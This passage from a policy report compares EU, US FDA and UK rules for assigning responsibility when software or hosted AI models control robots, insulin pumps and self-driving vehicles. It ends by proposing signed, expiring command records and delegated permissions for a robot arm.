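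Article 53 separately requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on a model up-to-date documentation of its capabilities and limitations. This duty has applied since August 2025, whether or not the finished system is high-risk. The documentation must cover the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into, acceptable uses, input and output formats, how the model interacts with outside hardware and software, and, where relevant, the data used to train and test it. The Act doesn't require suppliers to report how a new version's behaviour differs from the old one's, or whether anyone has tested that version near people.

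Some robot models may not count as general-purpose. Under a rule of thumb in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model is general-purpose if it was trained using more than 10^23 operations and can either generate language or turn text into images or video. Gemini Robotics ER 2 meets the second condition because it outputs text. A model that outputs only motor commands does not, but the guidelines leave room to argue that it is still general-purpose because it can do a wide range of tasks.

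### Logs, oversight and incident reports

The AI Act's operating duties are easiest to follow in a system to which they will apply directly. Suppose a hosted model monitors the pressure in a city's water pipes and closes valves to prevent bursts. An integrator sells the system and a water company runs it. Protecting a water supply is one of the Act's listed uses, so from December 2027 the duties fall like this:

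| Article | Duty | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build the system so that it automatically records relevant events | Integrator, as system provider |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Integrator, which may assign some measures to the water company |
| 19 | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Integrator |
| 26 | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Water company, as deployer |
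| 73 | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Integrator |

The model provider appears nowhere in the table. It would hold the system provider's duties only if it sold the finished system itself.

Article 12 requires logs that help identify risky situations and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system in use. It sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their bodies or faces. For systems that control valves or motors, it doesn't expressly require logs to record the time of a command or the version of the model that issued it, though it would be hard to identify a modification from a log without the version.

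Articles 19 and 26 require a company to keep only the logs under its control. The integrator's software can record what it sent to the model and what came back. Neither the integrator nor the water company controls the records on the model provider's servers, which might show when the model finished a command and exactly which version was running. No article obliges the model provider, as a mere supplier, to keep those records, so the integrator has to secure them in the written agreement. Six months is also a short time to keep logs when an injured person normally has three years to bring a claim under the Directive on product liability.

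Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. They must also be aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. They do not have to approve each command. The integrator must make this oversight possible, and the water company must find people with the training, authority and support to do it. Even if the integrator's remote helpers watch the system, the water company must make sure they are competent and allowed to shut it down.

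A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the system provider and the authorities. An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at the workplace.

After a *serious incident*, which includes death and serious harm to health, the deployer must immediately inform the system provider. The system provider must then report to the national authority as soon as it establishes a likely causal link, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The system provider must also investigate, and must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. With a hosted model, the model provider is the company most likely to alter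 the system, and it might release its next version within those 15 days without knowing that anybody was hurt. Article 73 binds the integrator, which usually cannot stop that release.

### The Machinery Regulation

The warehouse arm comes under the Machinery Regulation, which places most of its duties on the manufacturer. The manufacturer must assess the risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and design the machine to remove or reduce them. It must also keep the technical documentation for at least ten years and attach the CE mark to declare that the machine complies.

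The integrator is often legally the manufacturer. A robot arm that cannot yet perform a specific application is only *partly completed machinery*. Its maker documents it and supplies assembly instructions, and the company that turns it into a working picking station has to assess the whole station. An operator that builds a station for its own use is also a manufacturer.

Annex III of the regulation contains the safety requirements. Section 1.1.9, "Protection against corruption", begins by requiring that a machine be designed so that connecting another device to it, including a remote device that communicates with it, "does not lead to a hazardous situation". An arm that obeys a stale command from a distant server is unlikely to meet this requirement. The server is a device, and so is the integrator's computer in the warehouse, so the rule could apply even if the maker argues that the model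 itself is software and not a device.

The same section requires manufacturers to identify the software and data on which the machine's compliance depends and to protect them against accidental and deliberate corruption. The machine must be able to show at any time which installed software it needs to operate safely. It must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software and any change to that software or its configuration, legitimate or not.

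Section 1.2.1, on control systems, adds that a fault, a foreseeable human error or a foreseeable attack must not create a hazard. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not go beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at all times. The section also contains two recording rules:

| Record | How long |
|---|---|
| Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale | Five years after the upload |
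| Data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, in machines with self-evolving behaviour | One year after collection |

Under these design requirements, the manufacturer must build the machine so that it creates the records, but the rules don't specify which company stores them or where. The records' only stated purpose is to let a national authority check compliance, so an injured worker would still have to obtain them through the courts.

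A company that *substantially modifies* a machine becomes its manufacturer and has to assess it again. A change counts as substantial only if the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either adding guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or taking extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. This definition is narrower than the general one in the product liability rules.

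If the arm's higher speed limit means it now needs a scanner wired into its safety controls, and the maker had not planned for that speed, the integrator has substantially modified the arm. This is true even if the integrator leaves the scanner out, because the definition depends on what the change requires. If a plain fence would be enough, the integrator is not the arm's new manufacturer under this definition, though in most cases it will still be the manufacturer of the picking station.

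### An arm whose maker never foresaw the model

Suppose the device maker sells its arm in 2027 for repetitive work controlled by a factory computer. The integrator connects a general hosted model to the arm, but nobody relies on the model to protect people.

The device maker's duties depend on what it could foresee. Under the general principles of Annex III, a requirement applies only if the hazard exists under the conditions the manufacturer foresaw or in foreseeable abnormal situations. As under the Directive, a maker that gives its arm a network port can foresee that commands may arrive late, so the rule on remote devices applies to it. If the arm had no port and the integrator opened the casing to add one, the maker probably has no duty regarding the model.

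The integrator has the most duties. As the station's manufacturer, it must assess the arm, gripper, speed and model together. The assessment covers hazards foreseeable at the time of sale, including those from how the machine's behaviour is intended to evolve. If the integrator later has reason to believe that the station no longer complies, it must correct, withdraw or recall it.

The model provider has to document its model if the model is general-purpose, but doesn't have to test it on this arm or any other. The provider's update two days before the accident could in theory be a substantial modification, since the regulation covers changes "by digital means", and the provider would then be treated as the manufacturer. But an integrator that chose a hosted model presumably planned for updates, and a change the manufacturer planned is not a substantial modification. The integrator therefore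 had to assess the updated version before it existed, and nobody had a specific duty to test it with the arm when it arrived.

The operator has none of the deployer's duties in Article 26, because the system isn't high-risk. General workplace law still requires employers to assess risks, provide suitable equipment and train their workers. A warehouse operator that let people reach towards a fast-moving robot arm without any protection would struggle to show that it had met these requirements.

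The recording duties are just as uneven. The arm must keep evidence of a change to its speed limit, because the limit is part of its configuration. No rule specifically requires anyone to record the model update, since the model is neither installed on the arm nor safety software. No rule specifically requires a record of the age of the command that moved the arm, either. EU law therefore requires evidence of the integrator's change, but evidence about the provider and the missing command expiry depends on what the companies normally record.

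If the integrator had instead relied on the model to stop the arm for people, the station would probably need assessment by a notified body, and from August 2028 the new AI requirements would apply to it. The deployer's duties and the written agreement still would not apply, because the AI Act no longer extends them to machinery and the Commission doesn't have to copy them. The Commission may also lack the power to copy them, because delegated acts can only add health and safety requirements to Annex III, and those requirements bind manufacturers. It could require an integrator to obtain test results from its model supplier, but that would not oblige the supplier to provide them.

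### Whether the gap matters

Lawmakers defend the move by arguing that two overlapping laws would burden machine builders without making anyone safer. The Omnibus describes machinery as a specialised sector that needs its own rules, and requires the Commission to ensure protection "consistent with" the AI Act. According to its recitals, the old definition of a safety component could also have caused systems to be classed as high-risk without good reason. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026).

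Before the change, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) complained in *Embodied AI* that the overlap between the two laws created "confusing and tangled requirements" for robots. They also argued that existing robot rules suit highly autonomous, continuously learning systems badly, because such systems undermine the usual ways of testing. Moving machinery to Section B deals with the overlap but leaves the problem of autonomous, learning systems to delegated acts that the Commission has until August 2028 to put in place.

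Other critics think the EU still regulates too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and argues that they mainly give the EU more time. That is a fair description for medical devices and water systems, whose duties are delayed but largely unchanged. It fits machinery less well, because the AI Act will no longer require a written agreement between the system provider and the supplier of a hosted model.

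Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose a division of work that would close much of the gap. The company that develops a general model would test it under standard conditions and publish the results. Whoever adapts it would test the adapted version in the setting where it will run. If somebody keeps a copy of the base model, investigators can run both versions on the same input and see whether a harmful output comes from the original or the adaptation. Hacker and Holweg also want regulators to look at new risks as well as computing power when deciding whether an adaptation is significant. This makes sense for robots, because a small amount of tuning can change how an arm moves.

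Their proposal would have helped in the warehouse only if the rules had also covered updates. Otherwise, the integrator could have tested its station thoroughly on the day of sale and the provider could have tested the new version on its own benchmarks, but neither would have had to run the new version on that arm. Somebody would have to keep the update off the station until it had been tested on the arm.

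## How insulin pumps and self-driving vehicles divide responsibility in advance

Under the EU's machinery rules, no company had a specific duty to test the provider's update on the warehouse arm. Software also controls insulin pumps and self-driving vehicles, and several companies build each one, but their regulators assign such duties before anyone is hurt. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks each part of an insulin system separately and sets rules for how the parts connect. Britain requires a single organisation to be responsible for how a self-driving vehicle drives.

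### The three parts of an insulin system

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin and have to take it for life. Too much can make a person lose consciousness, and too little can also be fatal. An automated system measures glucose with a sensor under the skin, calculates a dose with an algorithm and delivers it with a pump. The FDA created a separate category for each part as the first product of its kind arrived:

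| Part | Rule | First product | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose sensor | 21 CFR 862.1355 | Dexcom G6 | March 2018 |
| Pump that accepts outside commands | 21 CFR 880.5730 | Tandem t:slim X2 | February 2019 |
| Dosing algorithm | 21 CFR 862.1356 | Tandem Control-IQ | December 2019 |

The three products work together as one system. The FDA puts all three categories in class II, the middle of its three risk classes. A later maker can get a similar product cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but the product must also meet the category's *special controls*, a list of conditions written for that part of the system.

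For sensors, the conditions are largely numerical. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) requires the maker to compare the sensor's readings with laboratory measurements of blood taken at the same time. For adults, the limits include:

| Sensor reading (mg/dL) | Distance from the laboratory value | Share of readings that must be this close |
|---|---|---|
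| Below 70 | 15 mg/dL | More than 85% |
| 70 to 180 | 15% | More than 70% |
| Above 180 | 15% | More than 80% |
| Any | 20% | More than 87% |

The percentages apply to the lower end of a 95 percent confidence bound, so a small study needs a better result than a large one. With 400 independent pairs of measurements, roughly 89.5 percent would have to meet the last limit, while with 10,000, about 87.6 percent would be enough. The sensor must also never read above 180 when the true value is below 70, because an algorithm might then give insulin to someone whose glucose is already dangerously low.

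The pump's maker must prove that the pump delivers the commanded dose. The FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) requires tests across the pump's full range of doses and under foreseeable changes in temperature and pressure. The pump must also detect hazards, such as a blocked tube, soon enough to be clinically useful.

The algorithm has no equivalent number. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires its maker to provide clinical data from the intended patients, and the FDA decides whether the results are good enough. This is probably unavoidable, because a laboratory can measure the true glucose level but not the correct dose, which depends on what the patient eats and does next. A robot arm's movement is more like the dose than the glucose reading, since there are many acceptable ways to pick up a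 box.

### Rules for the connection

An algorithm may normally take readings only from sensors that the FDA has cleared under the sensor rule, and may command only pumps cleared under the pump rule. The algorithm's label must list the compatible devices and the exact configurations. An integrator therefore can't legally sell an algorithm for a pump just because the pump has a Bluetooth radio. The warehouse arm had a network interface, but nobody had to show that controlling the arm through it was safe.

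The makers of the pump and the algorithm must each have a tested interface specification that covers secure pairing, reliable transmission, and the exchange of information such as battery level and remaining insulin. The pump and the algorithm must each keep working safely if they receive data outside the permitted range. Each maker also needs a procedure for giving the specification to other companies and checking that they have implemented it correctly.

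Both parts must keep a record of commands, confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections, and the pump must also record every delivery. The FDA considers it a health risk in itself when nobody can find the source of a dosing error, because the fault may happen again.

Complaints can also reach the wrong company. A patient whose glucose falls dangerously low may call the pump's maker even if the sensor was wrong. The FDA therefore requires the algorithm's maker to have a detailed plan that divides complaint handling, investigations and injury reports among the makers of the connected devices. In the warehouse case, such a plan would have made someone responsible for telling the provider about the injury.

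### One dose and one lost connection

Omnipod 5, made by Insulet, is a small pump that sticks to the skin and can take readings from a Dexcom sensor. Insulet makes both the pump and the algorithm installed on it, but the FDA (2025) cleared a version of the algorithm as a separate device in December 2025.

Suppose the sensor measures 190 mg/dL. It sends the reading to the pump, and the pairing between them ensures that the reading comes from this patient's sensor rather than someone else's nearby. The algorithm compares the reading with earlier ones and with the insulin already given, then calculates a small dose. It issues a command, the pump delivers the insulin and confirms the delivery, and the system records the command and the delivery. About five minutes later, the next reading arrives and the algorithm calculates again.

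If the patient later collapses from low glucose, investigators can work through the same steps. If a blood test showed 90 when the sensor reported 190, that points to the sensor. An excessive dose based on a correct reading points to the algorithm, and a delivery larger than the command points to the pump. But without a separate blood test, investigators may not know whether the reading was right, and a mechanical fault could make the pump's delivery record wrong.

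If a patient rolls over in bed and blocks the sensor's signal, Omnipod 5 switches to a limited mode after 20 minutes without sensor data, according to the clearance summary republished by Innolitics, a medical software consultancy. In this mode, the patient gets no more than the *basal* insulin, a steady background dose programmed in advance. Full automation resumes when a valid reading arrives.

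When an insulin pump stops receiving glucose readings, its *safe state*, the condition a device must enter when something fails, is a modest dose that somebody chose while the system was working normally. Stopping the pump would be wrong because the patient still needs some insulin, and continuing to correct an hour-old high reading could be worse. The rules require makers to test what happens during an interruption and after the connection returns. A robot arm that carried out old commands as if they were new would probably fail such a test.

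In 2024, Tandem recalled version 2.7 of its iPhone app because it could crash and restart repeatedly, and the resulting Bluetooth traffic drained the t:slim X2 pump's battery. The pump could then shut down earlier than the patient expected and stop delivering insulin, even if every reading and dose command was correct. The FDA gave the recall its most serious classification and had reports of 224 injuries and no deaths by mid-April 2024. The problem came from a new version of the app, not a change to the pump. Tandem made both, so there was no second company to hold responsible.

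The FDA's rules assign work to the makers, but state injury law decides who compensates the patient. A patient can usually still sue because these products did not go through the strictest federal approval, which blocked most state claims in *Riegel*.

### Changes the FDA clears in advance

A medical device maker normally needs a new FDA clearance before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is slow for machine learning software, which the maker may want to retrain every few months. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA clear a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device, so the maker can make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

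The FDA's guidance, first finalised in December 2024, expects a plan for AI software to have three parts:

- a description of each planned change,
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing it, with the results it must achieve, and
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how several changes might affect one another.

A maker of a dosing algorithm might plan to retrain it once a year on new patients' data. The protocol could require that, in a fixed set of recorded cases, the retrained version keep patients at a healthy glucose level for at least as long as before, without increasing the number of severe lows. Under the plan, the maker could not release a version that failed either test or change the device's intended use, such as by having it dose another drug.

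The FDA can also require the maker to notify it if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan. In effect, the regulator reviews the method of updating instead of each update. This approach is only as good as the tests in the protocol. For example, a plan that measured average glucose control but ignored children could allow an update that helped most patients but endangered a few.

### One organisation answers for the vehicle

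Britain assesses the finished vehicle. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government can authorise a vehicle to drive itself in specified places and circumstances. The vehicle must be able to travel safely, and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law, while "equipment of the vehicle" controls it. A car does not qualify if it needs a person to watch the road and be ready to step in immediately.

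Every authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, an organisation with general responsibility for making sure the vehicle continues to pass this test. The entity must have a good reputation, sound finances and the competence to do the job. A public register lists the entity for each vehicle. It could be the carmaker or the company that develops the driving software, and it remains responsible when a supplier's part goes wrong.

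The government can suspend an authorisation if the vehicle commits a traffic infraction or no longer passes the test, or on suspicion alone while it investigates. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) lists fines and orders to put things right among the other sanctions. An entity that misleads the regulator about safety can be prosecuted. The paper also describes independent inspectors who will look for the causes of accidents without assigning blame.

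The Act divides the remaining duties according to whether someone in the vehicle can take over. A person who sits within reach of the controls while the car drives itself is the *user-in-charge*. The UK Parliament gave this person immunity from offences that arise from how the vehicle drives, so the user-in-charge commits no crime if the car runs a red light. They must still be fit to drive, and they remain responsible for things like unpaid tolls.

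The car may issue a *transition demand*, which requires the user-in-charge to take control within a set time, for instance before the car leaves a motorway. The immunity ends when that time runs out, so a user who ignores the demand can be guilty of an offence that follows. But the authorisation rules must also require the car to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. If the car breaks that requirement and this causes an offence, the immunity continues.

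When a vehicle carries only passengers, or nobody, a licensed *no-user-in-charge operator* must detect and respond to problems during the journey. The operator and the authorised entity can be the same company. The operator's staff would work much like the remote helpers who assist packing robots. According to Shoosmiths' *The UK's roadmap for getting automated vehicles on the road*, the government has asked how it should regulate remote driving and how operators should manage outside suppliers.

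These rules directly address Elish's moral crumple zone, in which the nearest human takes the blame. The law sets out when the user-in-charge's defined period of responsibility starts, but a worker standing near a robot arm has no such protection.

### The insurer pays first

Under an earlier law, the UK Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the insurer of an automated vehicle is liable for injuries if the vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road or in another public place. The injured person, who may be inside or outside the vehicle, doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the vehicle was defective. The authorised entity and the operator don't have to compensate the injured person simply because they hold those roles.

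Suppose a self-driving van hits a pedestrian, whose loss is £120,000. If a court puts a quarter of the blame on the pedestrian for stepping into the road, the insurer pays £90,000. Anyone else liable to the pedestrian then has the same liability to the insurer. If a careless software update caused the accident, the insurer can try to recover the £90,000 from the company that released it.

The insurer still has to prove that case. Britain's statute on defective products dates from 1987 and follows the old EU directive, so it is unclear whether software on its own counts as a product. The insurer may therefore have to prove negligence, and it bears the loss if it fails. This is still better than leaving the pedestrian to do it, since the insurer has lawyers and engineers and can spread the cost over many policies. It can also charge more to insure vehicles that crash often, which gives their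 makers a reason to improve them. The insurer's case may depend on vehicle data recorders.

The 2018 Act also deals with owners who tamper with the software or fail to install an update they should know is critical to safety. An insurer may refuse to compensate such an owner, but it must still pay an injured third party, and can then reclaim the money from the owner as far as the policy allows. These rules suit a car whose owner decides when to install updates, so they have little bearing on a model that its provider replaces on a remote server.

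One objection to paying through the insurer is that a pedestrian hit by a human driver must prove that the driver was careless, but one with identical injuries from a self-driving car need not prove carelessness. The difference seems justified for now, because a court can judge a driver's behaviour far more easily than a neural network's. But the same protection would be equally justified for someone hit by a robot in a shop, which the 2018 Act doesn't cover.

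### What is in force in Britain

The authorisation system has not started. Under the Act, the government cannot authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles, approved by both Houses of Parliament, takes effect. Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament to expect the statement in 2027. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects full implementation in the second half of that year.

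The UK government's consultation on the draft principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes that self-driving vehicles should drive at least as well as a "careful and competent" human. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this standard too low for machines that never get tired or drunk. The government replied that it is already higher than the standard of an average driver, and that nobody has defined a measurable standard above it.

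A separate permit scheme for passenger services began on 15 May 2026 and allows trials without a driver. Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that no operator in London had completed even the first stage of an application by early September. Uber and Wayve, a British developer of driving software, began carrying paying passengers in September under the ordinary rules for hired cars. A licensed driver sits at the wheel and stays legally responsible for the journey even while the software drives.

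That driver does not have the user-in-charge's immunity and is in the position Elish describes. The insurer-first rule does not apply either, because under the 2018 Act a car counts as driving itself only if nobody needs to monitor it.

A fully driverless service in London would need a government permit and the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) calls for the authority to take over the licensing. The committee heard no convincing plan for protecting passengers during an assault or a medical emergency, the kind of problem a licensed operator will have to handle.

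### The two systems side by side

| | US insulin systems | British self-driving vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator checks | Each part and its connections | The whole vehicle, in specified places and circumstances |
| Who answers to the regulator | The maker of each part | The authorised entity, plus an operator if there is no user-in-charge |
| Who looks into a failure | The makers, under a plan drawn up beforehand | The regulator and independent inspectors |
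| Who compensates an injured person | Whichever company is liable under state law | The vehicle's insurer, which may then recover the money |

Under rules like the FDA's, the maker of the warehouse arm would have had to show how the arm handled late commands before anyone could connect a model to it. The higher speed would have needed separate tests. Under rules like Britain's, the worker could have claimed from an insurer without knowing about the late commands, the speed limit or the update, and a regulator could have suspended the station while it investigated.

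Certifying each part is better at preventing a bad connection and at finding out which part failed. It also lets companies specialise. With three sensors, three algorithms and three pumps, there are 27 possible systems but only nine parts to certify. This saves less work in practice, because an algorithm's maker still has to check and list each configuration it supports. Three sound parts can also make an unsafe system, and each maker may think that another is dealing with the problem. A single entity responsible for the whole system can't make that excuse, but it may have no power over a much larger supplier.

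### What a hosted model would require

The FDA's algorithm rule doesn't require the software to run on the pump, but the maker has to specify which devices may host the algorithm and ensure that they meet the specification. A data centre could in principle be one of them, if the patient stayed safe whenever the connection failed. A general-purpose model would be harder to use under the rule, even without the providers' bans on medical use. A company that used one to calculate insulin doses would have to produce clinical data for that exact use, and the data would cover only the version it had tested.

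A change control plan alone would not solve this, because it covers changes that the device's maker has described and tested. A general model's provider makes changes for all its customers at once and may not tell any of them what changed. The FDA's quality rules generally don't apply to a company that only supplies a component, and instead require the device's maker to control its suppliers. Since February 2026 those rules have followed the international standard ISO 13485, under which the maker's purchasing arrangements should include, where applicable, a written agreement that the supplier will notify it before making changes. OpenAI's standard promise to give notice only when an update materially reduces what the service can do would fall well short of such an agreement.

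In a workable arrangement, the device would keep using the model version that the FDA had cleared. When the provider released a new version, the device's maker would run it on recorded patient data without letting it control a pump, and would switch only if it passed the tests in the plan. The provider would have to keep the old version running in the meantime. Google shut down Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 about a month after releasing its successor, and a month would leave very little time for clinical testing.

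Britain's Act could cover a hosted model only if control from a data centre counted as control by "equipment of the vehicle". The entity would also have to show that the vehicle was safe wherever the authorisation let it drive, including tunnels and streets with poor reception. An authorisation for a type of vehicle must rest on an assessment that applies equally to every vehicle of that type, but if a provider gradually moved vehicles onto a new model, two identical vans could drive differently on the same day.

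The entity would answer for an unapproved update, so it would need the right to refuse one. The Act doesn't give it that right against a supplier, so the entity would have to secure it by contract. Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles* reports that the UK government plans to adopt UN Regulation 156, which requires vehicle makers to have a system for managing software updates. That would help with updates the maker controls. Some respondents to the government's call for evidence wanted the safety principles to cover third-party providers and the supply chain directly, but the government thinks many such matters are better handled in other parts of the system.

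### A responsible entity for other robots

Perlo and colleagues call for mandatory testing and certification of AI-driven robots and for clearer liability, and want governments to build on existing rules for robots and autonomous vehicles. One way to do this would be to extend the British idea and require a named, solvent entity for every robot that works near people. Hospitals, shops and warehouses could then check a register before letting a robot in, and a regulator would know whom to call after an accident. The integrator would be the obvious choice in most installations, because it selects the model, the machine and the settings.

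Dividing responsibility in advance is easier on roads than elsewhere, because vehicles already have registration plates and compulsory insurance, and a regulator can compare their driving with that of a competent human on the same streets. There is no agreed test of competence for folding laundry, lifting patients or picking boxes. A government could set a standard for each kind of work, but this would take years, and a single general standard would probably be too vague to enforce.

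Many integrators are also small, so a requirement of good financial standing could push them out and leave the market to a few large companies. Insurance would help a small integrator meet the requirement, but American insurers can now exclude injuries arising from generative AI. An authorised entity with that exclusion in its policy could do little to compensate anyone hurt by its robot.

The extension may help British workers less than it seems to. Employers in Britain must carry insurance for injuries to their staff. A 1969 law on defective equipment also treats an employer as negligent if a third party's fault makes work equipment defective and the defect injures an employee. A British worker with a broken wrist could therefore claim from the employer, but would still have to prove that somebody was at fault. The extension would do more for visitors, customers and patients, who have no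 employer's policy to claim on.

The most serious difficulty is that naming an entity as responsible does not give it control. If the integrator were responsible for the picking station but the provider could still replace the model overnight, the integrator would in effect be insuring the provider's decisions.

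## Checking who was allowed to give a command

An integrator responsible for a picking station has more control if the robot arm rejects commands from any model version the integrator hasn't tested. To do that, the arm has to check where each command came from and what the sender was allowed to command. An ordinary connection to a hosted model doesn't provide that information.

### What an API key proves

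Customers normally reach a hosted model with an *API key*, a long secret string that their software sends with each request. The provider uses the key to identify the account to bill. Twenty picking stations, a remote helper's screen and a test script on an engineer's laptop might all use the same key, and so can anyone who copies it. The key doesn't show who asked for a task, which model version answered or what speed limit was in force.

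An API key also doesn't provide the check the arm needs on who is commanding it, because the key only identifies the customer to the provider. If the arm obeys anything that arrives at its network port, the key gives it no protection.

Checking only at the start of a connection isn't enough. In the system that Modal built with Physical Intelligence, the robot connects once, then sends observations and receives actions over the same channel. If a provider changed the model while the robot was connected, the initial check would not detect it.

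*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *authentication*, which confirms who someone is, from *authorization*, which determines what they may do. *Delegation* means passing some of one's own authority to someone else. When a remote helper logs in, the system authenticates them. It may authorize them to pause the arm but not to raise its speed. The helper may pause the arm because the operator gave authority to the integrator, which delegated part of it to the helper.

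South and colleagues want outsiders to be able to verify whether they are dealing with an AI agent, which person it acts for, and whether that person has granted the necessary permission. Their examples are mostly online services, such as a travel site that takes a booking from an agent. In the warehouse, the arm would run these checks.

An agent often uses a person's login. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and recommends access tokens that name both the person and the agent. If the model and the remote helper shared the helper's login, the arm's log would show the helper's name beside every movement, including the one that broke the wrist. The helper could then be blamed for a movement that the model commanded.

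### A command record

The record below, like the accident, is an invented example. It is sent with each action chunk, and the arm checks it before moving. Several of its fields resemble those in *AGENTCAP* (2026), a design for software agents that puts the agent's name, the permitted action, the expiry and other details into a signed token.

| Field | Example | What the arm checks | What a refusal may mean |
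|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The integrator's control program | The operator has enrolled this program | An unknown program tried to move the arm, or nobody enrolled a legitimate one |
| Model version | Picking model 4.2 | The version is on the list of tested versions | The provider changed the model before anyone tested it here |
| Approval | Policy 17, from the operator's safety manager | The policy is in force and covers this task | Nobody approved the task, or somebody withdrew the approval |
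| Target device | Arm 3 | The name matches its own | The integrator's software chose the wrong arm |
| Permitted range | Up to 250 mm/s, picking area only | The movement stays within these limits and the arm's own | The model or the software asked for too much |
| Sequence number | 48,211 | The number is higher than the last one accepted | The command is a copy, or arrived out of order |
| Expiry | 10:14:07.900 | That time has not passed | The model or network was slow, or a clock is wrong |
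| Signature | Computed with the issuer's private key | It fits the record and the motor commands | Somebody or something altered the data, or used the wrong key |

A digital signature is a number that the issuer computes from the message and a secret *private key*. The arm checks the signature with the matching *public key*, which can't be used to create signatures. If anyone changes the speed or the expiry on the way, the check fails. The arm should check the signature first, because the other fields can't be trusted until it passes.

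For the permitted range, the arm compares the requested speed *v* with the limits in the policy and in its own settings:

*v* ≤ min(*v*<sub>policy</sub>, *v*<sub>arm</sub>)

Suppose the policy allows 250 millimetres per second and the integrator has raised the arm's own limit to 1,000. The arm still refuses a command to move at 600 because that exceeds the policy limit. This check works only if the integrator cannot rewrite the policy. If the same company issues the commands and sets the policy's range, it can set both limits to 1,000, and the signature then proves only that the company did so.

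The record's expiry should be counted from when the camera took the image, because the model chose the movement for that scene. If the image dates from 10:14:07.100 and stays usable for 0.8 seconds, the record expires at 10:14:07.900. If the record arrives at 10:14:08.300, an arm with an accurate clock refuses it, but an arm whose clock is half a second behind reads 10:14:07.800 and accepts it. If the clock may be wrong by up to half a second, the arm has to refuse commands half a second early, which leaves 0.3 of the 0.8 seconds. The later discussion of stopping the arm safely covers what it should do after refusing a command.

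The model version is the hardest field to verify. The integrator's program can only copy the version name it gets from the provider's service, so the integrator's signature does not commit the provider to anything. To be committed, the provider would have to sign the model's output together with the version. The provider could still run different software under the same name, but it would then have signed a false statement.

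These checks need not slow the arm much. One signature can cover a chunk of 48 actions, and an ordinary processor can verify it in well under a millisecond. In the research system that used chunks of that size, the network delay alone was about 87 milliseconds.

### What a refusal proves

A refusal shows which check failed, but often not who was at fault. A command may expire because the provider's model was slow, the operator's network was busy or the arm's clock was wrong. To tell these causes apart, investigators need times recorded at several points along the command path, which the next section covers.

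A rejected command doesn't move the machine, so it is seldom the direct cause of an injury. Rejected commands are more useful as evidence of what the companies knew. If a robot arm rejected forty late commands in a week and the integrator then switched off the check for expired commands, the integrator could hardly claim that a late movement was unforeseeable.

If the arm accepted a command whose record had plainly expired by the arm's own clock, the arm's check failed, and the device maker is normally responsible for that failure.

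In the constructed accident, the arm would have rejected the new model version until somebody had tested it and added it to the list. It would also have rejected any late command. It would have accepted the higher speed if the operator had approved it, but the policy would then have included the name of the person who approved it.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes another design for software agents, in which the system refuses an action if any required data is missing or if it cannot reach its evidence storage. This is a sensible default for sending money, but whether it is sensible for a machine depends on what happens after the refusal. An insulin pump that rejected every command during a logging fault would still need to deliver a safe background dose.

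### Passing permission along

In the warehouse, authority passes from the operator to the integrator, from the integrator to its control program, and sometimes on to a remote helper. Each of them should be able to pass on less authority than it has, but never more. *AGENTCAP* states this as a set of conditions on a new permission (marked with a prime) that someone derives from an existing one:

*a*′ = *a*,  *r*′ = *r*,  *b*′ ≤ *b*,  *e*′ ≤ *e*,  *d*′ < *d*

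Here *a* is the action, *r* is the resource (such as arm 3), *b* is the number of calls allowed, *e* is the expiry and *d* is how many more times somebody may pass the permission on. Suppose the operator lets the integrator move arm 3 until 18:00, with *d* = 2. The integrator passes this permission to its control program with *d* = 1, and the program passes it to a remote helper with *d* = 0. The helper cannot pass it on, and nobody in the chain can extend it beyond 18:00. The basic token has no field for speed or force, so a version for robots would need a further condition, such as *v*′ ≤ *v* for the highest permitted speed.

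A device can verify an *AGENTCAP* token's signature without contacting whoever issued it, which helps when the network is down. But the signature doesn't show whether someone has since withdrawn the permission. In this design, a gateway with up-to-date information checks for that. An arm that sometimes works offline could instead use permissions that last ten minutes, so that a withdrawal takes effect within that time.

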